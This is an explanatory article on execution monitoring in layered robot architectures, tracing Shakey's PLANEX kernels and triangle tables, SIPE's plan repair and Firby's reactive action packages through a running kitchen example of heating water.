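# Execution monitoring in three-layer robot architectures and its lessons for language-model planners

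## What execution monitoring is and why layers complicate it

Execution monitoring is checking, during and after a robot's actions, whether the world matches what the robot's plan requires. Plans depend on predictions about the physical world, which can be wrong. A gripper may slip, or a door that was open an hour ago may now be shut. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) encountered this problem around 1970 with Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned how to push boxes between rooms. From the late 1980s, many designers split a robot's software into three layers running at different speeds, and then had to decide which layer should do the checking. Designers of robots that take their plans from large language models face the same decision.

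Writers disagree about how much the term "execution monitoring" covers. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998), in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, include both detecting discrepancies between the world and the robot's internal picture of it and recovering from them. Fritz (2005), in the survey *Execution Monitoring*, also counts replanning, and adds that a plan can still work when it is no longer the best one available. Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003), in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, say that no definition is generally accepted. The narrower sense, detecting problems without repairing them, is more useful for asking where in a robot's software monitoring belongs, because the part best placed to notice a problem may be badly placed to fix it.

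### What a plan assumes

A plan is a set of actions, usually in order, that should lead from the present situation to a goal. A planner cannot try the actions out, so it works with descriptions of them. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains the descriptions used by STRIPS, the planner for the robot Shakey. Each description has a precondition, a statement that must be true before the action can be expected to work, and two lists of effects, the changes the action is supposed to make. The "delete list" holds statements that stop being true, and the "add list" holds statements that become true. The precondition for pushing a box through a doorway is that the robot and the box are both in the first room and the door connects that room to the second. The effects delete the old locations of the robot and box and add the new ones. STRIPS applies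 such descriptions to its model of the world until it reaches a model in which the goal holds.

STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts in its add and delete lists. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) names other simplifications: only one action happens at a time, nothing changes except through the planned actions, and actions take effectively no time.

None of that is true of a kitchen. Suppose a household robot has to heat some water. It is already at the sink with a pan in its gripper, and its plan has three steps.

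| Step | Preconditions | Effects | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the pan at the tap | Robot holds the pan; pan is under the tap | Pan contains water | Water has reached the fill line |
| Carry the pan to the stove | Robot holds the pan | Pan is on the burner | Pan rests on the burner and the gripper is open |
| Turn on the burner | Pan is on the burner; pan contains water | Burner is on | Burner is giving off heat |

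The last column lists success tests, the conditions that tasks must meet to count as done. A success test doesn't have to specify how the robot meets it. *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture* (Elsaesser and Slack, 1993) gives a routine for opening a door whose only test is that the door is not closed. If the door is unlocked, the robot turns the handle and pulls. If it is locked, the robot pounds it with a sledgehammer until it passes the same test.

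An expectation is a prediction of what the sensors should show, derived from the plan or from general knowledge. After the filling step, the camera should show water at the line. A litre of water should also add about a kilogram to the load on the robot's wrist, which isn't in the plan but follows from ordinary physics. An expectation is about a sensor reading, while an effect is about the pan itself, so either can be true when the other is false.

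Some mismatch between prediction and result is unavoidable. Fritz attributes part of it to what John McCarthy in 1977 called the qualification problem, the impossibility of listing every precondition of an action. Filling a pan also requires, among other things, that the water supply is on, that the spout has not swivelled away and that the pan has no hole in it. Outside events cause other mismatches. Most mismatches are harmless, however. Fikes and Nilsson point out that the actual state will rarely match the planned one exactly and does not need to, since most of any situation is irrelevant to the plan. If somebody moves a chair while the pan is filling, the robot should carry on unless the chair now blocks the way to the stove. Because a chair can sometimes matter, Fritz argues, a designer cannot simply leave chairs out of the model. Fritz found in 2005 that researchers had given very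 little attention to deciding which discrepancies matter.

### Acting without looking

Until about 1985, the dominant design for autonomous robots was sense-plan-act. In this design, as Gat (1998) describes it in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a sensing system turns camera or sonar data into a model of the world, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system issues the actions in the plan. Information flows one way, from sensors to motors. Researchers saw carrying out a plan as much like running a computer program, so they treated execution as the easy part and put their effort into planning and world modelling.

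Planning was slow, so the world could change enough to spoil the plan before the robot took its first step. And when a step turned out badly, the robot still went on to the next one, even though that step had been planned for a different situation. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to hit the emergency stop.

Gat's diagnosis centers on the program counter, which marks the next step in the plan. When the kitchen robot's counter reaches "turn on the burner", its position implicitly represents the assumption that a pan of water is on the stove. Because a sense-plan-act executor has no explicit statement of that assumption to compare with a sensor reading, it lights the burner even if the pan is empty.

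Kaelbling (1987) wrote in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that a robot could follow a plan blindly only in simple tasks and carefully engineered surroundings. A factory arm that handles the same part in the same position all day can work this way.

Shakey, the usual example of sense-plan-act, had an execution monitor that decided after each step whether the plan was still on track. Fikes and Nilsson recall that the team had to write it because Shakey's actions so often produced a state different from the predicted one. *Robotic Systems Architectures and Programming* (Kortenkamp and Simmons, 2008) is therefore a little unfair to Shakey when it presents the robot as an example of sense-plan-act and describes that approach as executing a plan without directly using the sensors behind the model. Execution monitoring existed near the start, though much of the planning research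 that followed did without it.

Rodney Brooks responded to the failures in the opposite way, by doing away with plans. His 1986 subsumption architecture used many small behaviours that connect sensors directly to motors. Such a robot has no plan that can become outdated, but it also has none from which to derive expectations. Kortenkamp and Simmons report that designers found it very hard to combine these behaviours to pursue a distant goal.

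### Three layers at three speeds

The three-layer designs kept the fast loops, put a planner back on top and added a program between the two. Names for the layers vary between systems. Gat calls the planner the deliberator, the middle program the sequencer and the fast loops the controller.

The controller, at the bottom, consists of feedback loops that link sensors to motors. A skill is a control routine that the layer above can start and stop. In the kitchen, one skill might keep the pan level while the robot rolls across the floor, and another might steer the pan under the spout. The sequencer, in the middle, selects skills, records what has happened and responds to how the skills turn out. If the pan will not fit under the tap from the left, the sequencer tries another approach that a programmer has supplied. The deliberator, at the top, plans by predicting future states. It planned for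 the robot to fill the pan before lighting the burner, and it has to find another way to heat the water if the stove turns out to be broken.

*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) gives typical cycle times for 3T, a three-layer design that they used on several robots. The controller's cycle takes on the order of milliseconds, the sequencer's takes tenths of a second, and the deliberator's takes seconds to tens of seconds. Gat stresses that what counts as slow depends on the environment, so a planner would be fast enough for the bottom layer if the world changed slowly enough. In practice, the sequencer may switch skills several times while the deliberator works on a problem. Gat also distinguishes the layers by their memory. The controller keeps almost none, the sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the deliberator keeps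 predictions.

The layers also receive different data. In 3T, skills pass images and sonar values to each other at high speed, but the link between the controller and the sequencer carries little data. The sequencer sends down commands to start and stop skills, and the controller sends up events, which signal that it has detected a condition the sequencer specified. The sequencer of a 3T-style kitchen robot would therefore receive a short message that the pan is full, not the picture of the water.

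The arrangement has lasted. *Robot System Architectures*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, still lists the three-tiered design among the most commonly used.

### Four ways for the pan to go wrong

A step can fail. For example, if the spout has swivelled, the water runs down the side of the sink and the pan stays empty. If some part of the software runs the success test, the test comes out false and the robot has a chance to try again. The Stanford notes give the example of a locked door, where the bottom layer should eventually detect that the door isn't opening and report this upward.

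A step can also succeed while the robot's sensors indicate otherwise. Clear water in a shiny pan is hard for a camera to see, so the robot may register an empty pan, keep filling it and flood the worktop. Conversely, it may mistake glare on the bottom of an empty pan for water. Gat mentions a similar problem with sonar, where a mirror-like reflection produces a reading that does not show the obstacle ahead. A better success test does not help, because the sensor data it relies on is wrong. Shakey's monitor could not catch such errors because, by Fikes and Nilsson's own account, it accepted sensor feedback as correct and had no step for looking again.

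A robot can also achieve an effect and later lose it. The pan may be full at the sink, and correctly pass the test there, but lose half its water on the way to the stove. Or someone in the household may see a pan of water left standing and empty it. "Pan contains water" has to hold from the end of the first step until the third, which makes it a maintained condition, one that must stay true beyond the end of a single action. A test at the end of each step can miss its loss. Elsaesser and Slack discuss a similar problem, a door that must stay open while a robot carries out a repair. One remedy they suggest is to post a notice asking people not to close it. De Giacomo and colleagues study a robot that builds towers of blocks while another agent sometimes interferes by moving a block. They assume that the robot observes every such interference, but concede that this seems dubious in practice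 and suggest that the robot could instead infer the interference from what has changed.

In the last error, every step in the plan goes well, but the robot leaves the tap running. It fills the pan, tries to close the tap, and doesn't notice that the handle has stuck. It then carries the pan over and lights the burner, and the water boils. The plan doesn't mention the tap, so under the STRIPS assumption the planner's model still has it off, as it was before the robot arrived. Neither of the later steps has a precondition that would reveal the mistake. Fikes and colleagues distinguished an action's important effects, which the plan needs, from its side effects. A monitor that checks only what the rest of the plan requires can ignore a chair that somebody moved, but it also misses the running tap. It would miss the damage in the sledgehammer example too, because a smashed door still counts as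 not closed.

### Which layer should check

When water spilled from the pan on the way to the stove, the robot had all the information needed to catch the spill, but no single layer had enough of it. The force sensor in the robot's wrist measured a half-kilogram drop in load, but the controller's carrying skill used that reading only to keep the pan steady. The sequencer had a record that the carrying step was under way, and the success test for that step, a pan resting on the burner, came out true. Only the deliberator's plan contained the link between the water and the burner, and the deliberator receives no weight readings.

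A designer can send the sensor data up to the deliberator or the reasons down to the controller, and both options have drawbacks. The sensor data must pass through a narrow channel to a program that may take ten seconds to respond. Sending the reasons down loads a fast loop with tests unrelated to its own job, and somebody has to work out in advance which tests to send.

Execution monitoring can't rely only on skills that report their own failures, even if those skills are well made. Kortenkamp and Simmons explain why with the example of a robot that delivers office mail. People could take advantage of its obstacle avoidance to herd it into a closet. The avoidance skill would be working perfectly and would have no failure to report, so the sequencer has to detect that the robot is nowhere near its route.

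Even when a layer correctly signals a failure, the layer above can easily fail to act on it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, by Poole and Mackworth, includes a layered controller for a delivery robot. Its middle layer drives toward a target until the robot arrives or 200 steps have passed, then signals to the top layer whether the robot arrived. The top layer's code, as printed, moves on to the next place on the list in either case. The controller is a deliberately simple teaching example.

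Another option is to monitor in several places. *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans* (Fernandez and Simmons, 1998) describes a hierarchy of monitors for an indoor robot, in which general monitors cover unanticipated situations and more specific ones detect particular problems quickly. In the kitchen, a general monitor might check for water anywhere outside a pan or a drain, and would detect the running tap once the sink overflowed. The designer would have to supply that rule from knowledge of kitchens, because it cannot be derived from a three-step plan for heating water.

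## Checking a plan against its own assumptions: Shakey and SIPE, 1971–1985

Shakey's planner, STRIPS, reasoned about descriptions of actions, while separate programs drove the motors and read the bump sensors. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, distinguished an action from the robot's description of it, and the outside world from the robot's model of it. A proof that a plan would reach its goal applied only to the descriptions. For example, a box could slip off Shakey's push bar, but the description of pushing did not include slipping, so STRIPS could prove that a box would reach the door and the box could still end up in the middle of the room. Munson held that a robot must be able to monitor the success of its plan when its software cannot fully model its surroundings, which is always true in a real building.

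The Shakey project ran from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson 1984, *Shakey The Robot*), and its plan monitor came late. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX1, a program for carrying out STRIPS's plans. Fikes wanted it to skip steps that had become unnecessary, and to notice when a step had failed and then either repeat part of the plan or call for a new one. PLANEX1 used the same device, the kernel, for both purposes.

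### What the rest of the plan needs

A kernel is the set of statements that must hold at some point in a plan for the rest of the plan to work. A plan of n actions has n + 1 kernels, one before each action and one at the end. PLANEX1 computes them backward. The last, K(n+1), contains the statements that STRIPS used to prove that the goal would hold. For every earlier point,

K(i) = P(i) ∪ [K(i+1) − A(i)]

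where P(i) is the set of statements that STRIPS used to prove the preconditions of action i, and A(i) is the set of statements that action i adds to the model. In words, the robot needs whatever action i requires, plus everything in the next kernel that action i will not itself supply.

In the three-step plan for heating water, suppose the goal is a pan of water on a lit burner. K(4) is "burner is on", "pan is on the burner" and "pan contains water". The third step lights the burner, so K(3) is just "pan is on the burner" and "pan contains water". The second step puts the pan on the burner and requires the robot to be holding it, so K(2) is "robot holds the pan" and "pan contains water". K(1) is "robot holds the pan" and "pan is under the tap".

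Carrying the pan only requires holding it, but K(2) also includes the water because the burner step will need it. A robot that checked only each step's own preconditions would carry an empty pan to the stove before it found anything wrong.

None of the four kernels includes "tap is off", because it is neither part of the goal nor a precondition of any step. Shakey's designers wanted this selectivity. In *Research and Applications*, SRI's report on the project for the year to October 1971, Raphael, Duda and colleagues give the example of a plan for turning off a light that also leaves the robot facing a certain way. If nothing later depends on the direction, the monitor ignores it. A designer who cared about the tap could add "tap is off" to the goal, but would have to think of it beforehand. The condition would then belong to all four kernels, because no step in the plan supplies it, and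 every kernel would be false if the model showed the tap running.

Fikes states that if kernel K(i) is true in the robot's surroundings, and the actions have the effects listed in their descriptions, then actions i to n can run and will complete the task. PLANEX1 could not check either condition directly. It tested kernels against the model and assumed that the descriptions of future actions were correct. Munson had pointed out both gaps.

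A false kernel does not always mean that the plan will fail. Fikes compared kernels to the assertions that Robert Floyd had used to verify computer programs, and called both necessary and sufficient for success. But Raphael and colleagues point out that a kernel records only the statements behind the one proof STRIPS found, and a precondition can often be proved in several ways. Suppose a step needs some pushable box in the room and STRIPS based its proof on one particular box. If somebody takes that box away and leaves another pushable box, the kernel is false, but the step could still go ahead.

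### Searching back from the goal

Before each action, PLANEX1 looks for the latest kernel that is true in the model. It checks K(n+1) first, and if that is true, the task is done. Otherwise it checks K(n), then K(n−1), and so on. If K(i) is true, it runs action i and then searches again from K(n+1). If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS.

The procedure uses the contents of the model to find the robot's place in the plan, so it doesn't need the program counter that Gat blamed for the failures of sense-plan-act. If an action fails, its kernel is usually still the latest true one, so the robot tries again. If luck makes some steps unnecessary, a later kernel is already true and the robot skips them. Fikes and colleagues call the backward search "rather optimistic". They also mention that STRIPS occasionally planned a pointless detour, an action followed by its exact reverse, and that PLANEX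 skipped it because the situation was the same before and after.

The search had to take little computation. To test a kernel, PLANEX1 used a theorem prover to check whether its statements followed from the model, which typically held about 160 statements by 1972. Many statements occur in several kernels, so Fikes arranged them in what he called an execution table, which let the program test each one only once. By 1972 the group called it a triangle table and credited Munson with suggesting that they try a tabular form. The table for the pan example is shown below.

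| Needed for | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: fill the pan | Robot holds the pan; pan is under the tap | | | |
| Step 2: carry it to the stove | Robot holds the pan | | | |
| Step 3: turn on the burner | | Pan contains water | Pan is on the burner | |
| Goal | | Pan contains water | Pan is on the burner | Burner is on |

Each kernel K(i) is a rectangle in the table that runs from the row for step i down to the goal, and from the "true at the start" column across to the column for step i−1. PLANEX1 scans from left to right along the bottom row and then works upward. If it finds no water in the pan, that one failed proof rules out K(4), K(3) and K(2), so PLANEX1 goes straight to K(1). In general, if a statement in the column for step j is false, the next candidate is K(j). If a statement in the "true at the start" column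 is false, no candidate remains, because no step in the plan can restore it. Fikes and colleagues conjectured that no other order of testing would need fewer tests on average.

### Three boxes and a closed door

Fikes traced one task from start to finish. He called it an "anticipated scenario", so it shows how he expected PLANEX1 to behave and is not a record of a run. The robot has to push three boxes together so that B1 is next to B2 and B2 is next to B3. The robot, B1 and B2 are in room R1, and B3 is in room R2. The model has three errors: it misplaces B1, which is already next to B2; it omits box B5; and it lists door D1, between the two rooms, as open when it is closed. STRIPS produces a six-step plan from this model.

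1. Go to B1.
2. Push B1 to B2.
3. Go into R2.
4. Go to B3.
5. Push B3 into R1.
6. Push B3 to B2.

PLANEX1 begins with K(7), the goal. "B1 is next to B2" is false in the model, and since step 2 was supposed to add it, only K(1) and K(2) remain possible. K(2) requires the robot to be next to B1, which it isn't. K(1) is true, so the robot sets off for B1 and runs into B5. The program that carries out the "go to" action backs the robot up, takes a picture of the obstacle, enters B5 in the model and returns control.

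None of the statements in the table has changed, so the second search also ends at K(1) and the robot repeats step 1. This time it steers around B5 and arrives at B1's position in the model, but touches nothing. The "go to" program takes another picture and corrects that position in the model.

Now the model shows B1 next to B2. The goal still fails because B3 is not next to B2. K(6) fails because B3 is not in R1, and K(5) and K(4) fail because the robot is not in R2. K(3) is true, so PLANEX1 runs step 3 and never runs step 2. The robot drives to door D1, finds it closed, and the program for changing rooms corrects the model.

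That correction invalidates the plan. "D1 is open" was in the model at the start and no step adds it, so without it no kernel is true. PLANEX1 gives every kernel to STRIPS as a separate goal, because a short plan may bring the robot back to some point on the old one. STRIPS finds a plan that reaches K(6). The robot goes through two other doors and a third room into R2, moves to B3, and pushes B3 back to R1 by the same route. Fikes assumes that this detour succeeds. PLANEX1 then returns to the original table, finds that only "B2 is next to B3" is missing, and runs step 6.

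The kernels did what Fikes wanted here, but they detected none of the three errors. The "go to" program found B5 and the true position of B1, and the program for changing rooms found the closed door. PLANEX1 determined how each correction affected the plan. It could not determine that the first two steps had never been necessary until the camera corrected the model.

### The price of a new plan in 1972

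Fikes and colleagues wrote in 1972 that many of the difficulties of execution would disappear if the robot made a whole new plan after every step, but they rejected the idea because it would obviously take too much computation. Their timings support this. On SRI's PDP-10 computer, a four-step plan took 3 minutes 5 seconds, including the time to prepare its triangle table, and a seven-step plan took just over 14 minutes. Reusing pieces of stored plans cut the time for the second problem to 4 minutes 37 seconds, which is still a long wait between steps.

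The objection is only about planning time, so it weakens as planning becomes faster. Constant replanning would still have depended on the model, though. With B1 in the wrong place in the model, a new plan would have sent the robot to the same empty patch of floor.

The 1972 version of PLANEX did include a substitute for replanning that took little computation. It stored plans in a general form, with blanks in place of particular doors, rooms and boxes, and could fill the blanks differently during execution. Raphael and colleagues planned an experiment to demonstrate this. Shakey would set out through an intermediate room to block a doorway with a box. The experimenters would put an unknown box in front of the door on Shakey's planned route out of that room. When Shakey detected the box, PLANEX would fit the same general plan to two other doors and continue without calling STRIPS. Refilling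 the blanks also removes some of the false alarms caused by relying on a single proof, since a different box can replace one that has gone.

### The routines that wrote the model

Raphael and colleagues divide Shakey's system into five levels. The vehicle and its communication links are at the bottom. The next level contains low-level actions, such as rolling forward a given distance, and the one above it contains "intermediate-level actions", which are routines for jobs such as pushing a box or going through a door. STRIPS and PLANEX are at the top. The intermediate routines correspond to skills in the later three-layer designs, although they did more of their own recovery than many later skills.

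The designers wrote each routine as a table of conditions and responses. The top line tests whether the job is already done, and lower lines describe situations further from success. The program reads down until it finds a line whose condition is true, carries out the response, and normally starts again at the top. PLANEX searches in much the same way on a larger scale, but here a programmer wrote the conditions by hand. In the basic pushing routine, one line checks whether the box is near enough to its target, another whether the robot knows the box's position well enough to continue, and others whether the box has gone too far or hit a wall. To prevent endless retries, a counter allows each line's response three times by default, and the routine gives up when the same line comes up a fourth time.

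A routine returns control in the same way whether it finished the job, found no line that applied or ran out of attempts, so the program that called it has to test for the intended result. Raphael and colleagues explain that this seemed much simpler than making each routine infer its caller's purpose. This division is sensible as long as the caller can test independently, but PLANEX could only test by reading the model, which the routines themselves updated. For example, the routine for blocking a door pushes a box in front of it and then replaces the statement "unblocked" with "blocked" in the model. If the box has stopped short of the doorway and the routine has not detected this, PLANEX reads "blocked" and continues.

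The routines also interpreted sensor readings, and how they interpreted a collision depended on whether the model marked the room's contents as known or unknown. If Shakey bumped into something in a room with unknown contents, a vision routine looked for a new object to add to the model. If the contents were known, the robot was assumed to have hit nothing new, so it looked for a landmark to correct its position in the model. The model recorded both the bump and whether the room's contents were known, but none of the actions that STRIPS planned with had either statement as a precondition, so neither entered the kernels that PLANEX checked.

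Shakey did have one safeguard against an inaccurate model. The model stored the robot's position and an estimate of the error in that position, and the estimate grew with every movement. When it passed a set tolerance, a routine photographed a nearby feature such as a doorjamb, calculated the robot's actual position and reset the estimate. The model held a similar estimate for each box, and when a box's position became too uncertain during a push, a routine photographed the box and corrected the position. Statements about doors had no such estimate, so in Fikes's scenario "D1 is open" stayed in the model until the robot reached the door.

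### SIPE: repairing a plan from typed reports

More than a decade later, SRI built a monitor with no routines underneath it. SIPE, the System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring, produced plans at several levels of detail, with branches that could run in parallel. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) had a mobile robot in mind, but a person at a keyboard entered the observations as predicates, statements such as "block D is on block R2" that the planner could use directly. Wilkins calls turning a camera image into such a statement the "pixels to predicates" problem, which he considers crucial for robots but leaves to future research. The journal version, *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985), also assumes that observations arrive as predicates.

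The assumption let him concentrate on repair. A SIPE plan records why each part is there. A condition carries a link to the later step that depends on it, so the program can determine how long the condition must stay true. In the kitchen, "pan contains water" would carry a link to the burner step. Links also cover conditions that were already true, which the planner did not have to achieve but must preserve.

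When someone types in an unexpected fact, SIPE assumes that the action just completed had all its expected effects, then inserts an imaginary action called "Mother Nature" to account for the unexpected ones. It uses deductive rules to work out the consequences. From "D is on R2", for example, it deduces that R2 is no longer clear and that D has left the table. It then searches the rest of the plan for six kinds of problems, each with a standard repair.

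| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| The last action's purpose is no longer achieved | Add that purpose to the plan as a new goal |
| A condition that must stay true for a later step has become false | Try a different object that satisfies it; otherwise make the condition a goal again |
| A coming action depends on an unknown value, such as an object's location | Insert a test of whether the value is known |
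| A condition that the plan expected to find true later will be false | Make it a goal |
| A precondition that justified part of the plan will be false | Try a different object; otherwise remove that part and plan again from the goal above it |
| Results that parallel branches should have left in place are missing | Add goals to restore them |

The ordinary planner then solves any new goals and checks that the solutions don't interfere with the rest of the plan. SIPE can also shorten a plan when an unexpected event helps, if the cut causes no problems later. Wilkins wanted to preserve as much of the old plan as possible. He contrasts SIPE with a 1975 system by Philip Hayes that deleted everything that depended on an invalidated decision, including parts that would still have worked.

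Wilkins gives two runs on toy blocks. In both, SIPE has to put block A on block C and any blue block on any red one, and it plans to put B2 on R2. After A has moved, the user types that D has appeared on R2. In the first run, SIPE looks for another clear red block, finds R1, and puts B2 there without changing anything else. In the second, R1 is not allowed, so the search for a substitute fails. SIPE then makes "R2 is clear" a goal, adds a step that moves D to the table, and puts B2 on R2 as planned. Unlike Fikes's scenario, these are real runs of the program, but the world in them consisted only of what the user typed.

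Wilkins did not expect SIPE's general repair program to do very well until somebody tuned it for a particular setting. He had designed a language for writing such advice, for instance what to do when an arm drops something, but had not yet implemented it. SIPE also had no check for repeatedly applying the same repair to the same recurring error, a loop that Shakey's routines had prevented with a simple counter. Better records of purpose also did not help SIPE detect the problem of the running tap. If a person typed in that the tap was on, SIPE would add the fact to its model but find no problem unless some rule connected the tap to a condition in the plan.

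In *High-Level Planning In A Mobile Robot Domain*, Wilkins (1986) later applied SIPE to planning for an indoor robot, which required an interface between the planner and lower-level routines. His 1984 report had already identified a problem that such an interface would have to solve. SIPE assumes that nothing has gone wrong beyond what it has been told and what it can deduce. If it is told that block A is not on block B, where it should be, it concludes only that B is clear, provided no other block is on it. It does not check whether B is still in place, though a robot might do well to. Wilkins argued that extra checks could take a mobile robot a great deal of effort unless it had good knowledge of its particular surroundings with which to choose the worthwhile ones.

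## Reactive action packages: moving the check to the middle layer, 1987–1993

PLANEX and SIPE started from a complete plan and checked whether events had invalidated it. If so, a planner had to supply new steps. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe this as the usual arrangement. They object that in many settings a robot gets much of the information about how best to reach a goal only while carrying out the plan. Their example is a traveller who finds out about the traffic on the way from home to the airport.

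In *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*, Firby (1987) proposed the reactive action package (RAP), a single structure for both monitoring and replanning. A RAP is a small program for one task, such as filling a pan. It contains a success test and one or more methods for making that test true. Each method has a list of steps and a context, a condition that must hold for the method to be worth trying. An interpreter runs the packages and compares their success tests and contexts with RAP memory, a store of statements about the world that the system updates as the robot acts and senses. 3T later adopted RAPs for its sequencer.

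### Filling a pan with a RAP

A package for the first step of the water-heating plan might look like this.

| Part of the package | Contents |
|---|---|
| Success test | Pan contains water |
| Method A | Context: the counter to the left of the sink is clear. Steps: bring the pan under the spout from the left, open the tap, close the tap, look into the pan |
| Method B | Context: the counter to the right of the sink is clear. Steps: the same, from the right |

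The interpreter first runs the success test. If memory already lists water in the pan, the task ends before the robot moves, much as PLANEX skipped steps that had become unnecessary. If the pan is empty and both sides of the sink are clear, the interpreter picks method A. Each step in the method is a task with its own package, and the interpreter works down through these packages until it reaches actions the robot can perform directly.

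Suppose the spout has swivelled to one side. The robot puts the pan where the spout normally is, opens the tap and closes it again. Each step passes its own test, but the water has gone down the drain, so when the robot looks into the pan, it records "pan is empty" in memory. The interpreter returns to the package and repeats the success test. Finishing a method does not count as finishing the task, so the interpreter tries method B, which fails in the same way. It then goes back to method A, since a method that failed once may work the next time. If somebody has straightened the spout in the meantime, method A works, even though the software never identified what was wrong.

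If nobody straightens the spout, the robot could repeat this cycle indefinitely. The interpreter therefore limits how many times a task may try each method without success. With a limit of two, methods A and B each fail twice, and on the fifth pass the interpreter declares a futile loop and the task fails. Shakey's pushing routine had a similar counter. Such a counter cannot distinguish a spout that will stay crooked from a gripper that slips occasionally. Firby later added a clause that let programmers set the limit separately for each package, but he called it "still a hack", a substitute for the understanding of the situation that a good planner would supply.

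The failure goes up to the package that requested a full pan, which may have another method, such as using an electric kettle. Firby's *An Architecture for A Synthetic Vacuum Cleaner* describes the RAP system as working on a task "tenaciously" until it has succeeded or tried every possible method. The planner can therefore hand over a step at any level of detail and treat it as a single action. The RAP system tries to guarantee that the action succeeds if the task is possible and fails predictably if it is not.

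### Checking as part of acting

Firby's design did not need a separate monitoring module because the RAP interpreter uses the result of each success test to choose between ending the task and trying another method. Without these tests, the interpreter would not work at all. PLANEX without its kernel tests could still move the robot by issuing the planned actions in order, as sense-plan-act robots did.

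The interpreter has no separate replanning module either. When a method fails, it takes another from a library that programmers wrote in advance. This requires far less computation than making a new plan, which took STRIPS minutes. Firby justifies the library on the grounds that a robot typically finds itself in situations much like those it has met before. However, the robot has no method for a situation that no programmer foresaw. If both sides of the sink are cluttered, neither method's context is true and the task fails, although a planner might have produced a plan to move the clutter.

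A PLANEX kernel listed everything that the rest of the plan needed, while a success test describes only the goal of its own task. If water spills on the way to the stove, the package for filling the pan has already finished, and the package for carrying the pan tests only whether the pan is on the burner. The package for heating the water could detect the loss if its own test required water in the pan, but only at the end, and only if the robot looked again. Success tests can also catch a failure that PLANEX would have missed, such as a tap left running. Closing the tap is now a task with its own success test, so if the handle sticks and the robot checks the flow, the interpreter tries again.

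McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, addressed problems like the spilled water with a construct called a protection, which consists of a statement that should stay true, a register that tracks it, and a repair. If the register becomes false, the robot suspends its main activity and runs the repair. If the repair doesn't work, the activity fails. In one example, a robot has to carry a box across a grid while another command makes it wait at least 30 seconds and then release whatever it is holding. If it releases the box on the way, the protection makes it pick the box up again.

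McDermott contrasts this with the classical view that a planner must prevent all such lapses. He still thought some were worth preventing, and his planner could move the release to before or after the journey. The protection depends on how well its register matches the protected statement. In the example, the statement is "carrying the box", but the register shows only whether the hand is empty, so a robot holding a ball instead would pass the check. McDermott left it to the plan to keep the register and the statement in agreement, and he tested his system only in a simulated world.

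RAPs have the same weakness, because the interpreter tests its memory rather than the pan. If glare causes a vision routine to enter "pan contains water", the interpreter records the task as successful even though the pan is dry. The way statements were added to memory therefore mattered as much as the tests, and the original RAP system used a simple method that did not work on a physical robot.

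### A cup with three ways to hold it

In *Qualitative Vision and Action*, a report on their robotics project at the University of Chicago, Firby and Swain (1994) write that the original system controlled a simulated robot with atomic actions. Each action was an indivisible step that ran from start to finish and then returned a result. The Chicago robot was physical, with two cameras, sonar and infrared sensors, and an arm with a jaw gripper. Its obstacle avoidance and other control routines ran continuously, some of them on board, while the RAP interpreter ran on a Macintosh that communicated with the robot by radio modem.

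In the working note *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control*, Firby (1993) identifies two assumptions that made the original system hard to use on such a machine. The system assumed that controlling a robot means putting atomic actions in order, and that only those actions need to update memory.

Both assumptions depend on an action having a definite end that it can detect for itself. Firby's counterexample is grasping a cup. The robot may wrap its hand around the cup, pinch the rim or take hold of the handle. Each grip needs a different hand shape and arm motion, and succeeds under different conditions. Touch sensors in the palm may confirm a grip around the cup, but confirming a grip on the rim may require sensors in the fingertips. A single grasping routine with one built-in test would reject some good grips or accept some bad ones. Firby concluded that the RAP system should choose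 both the motion and the sensor readings that count as success or failure.

The same signal can also mean opposite things. In the vacuum-cleaner paper, Firby considers a routine that signals that the robot cannot move forward. If the robot is crossing a room, an obstacle is probably in the way, but if its task is to follow a hallway to its end, it may have arrived. A contribution to *Lessons Learned from Implemented Software Architectures for Physical Agents* (1995) gives a similar example from a robot that combined RAPs with skills. A short reading on the forward sensor might come from something the robot should avoid, or from the ticket counter it is trying to reach.

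A routine in the controller cannot settle such questions, because only the sequencer has a record of why it started the routine. When the interpreter breaks a task into smaller ones, it records which task led to which, and Firby wanted it to use this record to interpret the signals. This is the strongest reason in his work for putting the check in the middle layer. Even a short message from the controller is enough if the sequencer can relate it to a goal.

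### Starting skills and waiting for events

Firby's note replaces atomic actions with sets of skills that the sequencer can enable and disable. A primitive action, the lowest kind of task in a RAP, enables some skills and waits for an event from the controller. The programmer writes a "wait-for" clause in the sequencer's code to specify the event and whether it means success or failure, so the same event can end one action in success and another in failure.

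The note's example is an action that locates a numbered tag. It requires a skill that tracks the scanner's targets to be running already, and it starts three more, including one that locates the tag and one that tracks obstacles by sonar. If the event "tag location found" arrives, the action succeeds, returns the result "tag found" and passes on a confidence value. If its time limit expires first, the action fails with the result "tag not found". In either case the three skills stop.

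When an action ends, the RAP system automatically cancels the events the action was waiting for, but leaves its skills running unless the definition lists them for disabling. This is useful if a skill has to keep hold of an object for the next step. However, if the programmer forgets to list a skill, it can keep running after it is no longer needed.

The interpreter collects events only at certain points in its cycle, so the controller has to queue them and record any requested sensor values when each event occurs. Otherwise, the robot might have moved by the time the sequencer reads its position a second later. Firby also allowed direct queries for current readings, so a programmer could choose between those and the values recorded with the event.

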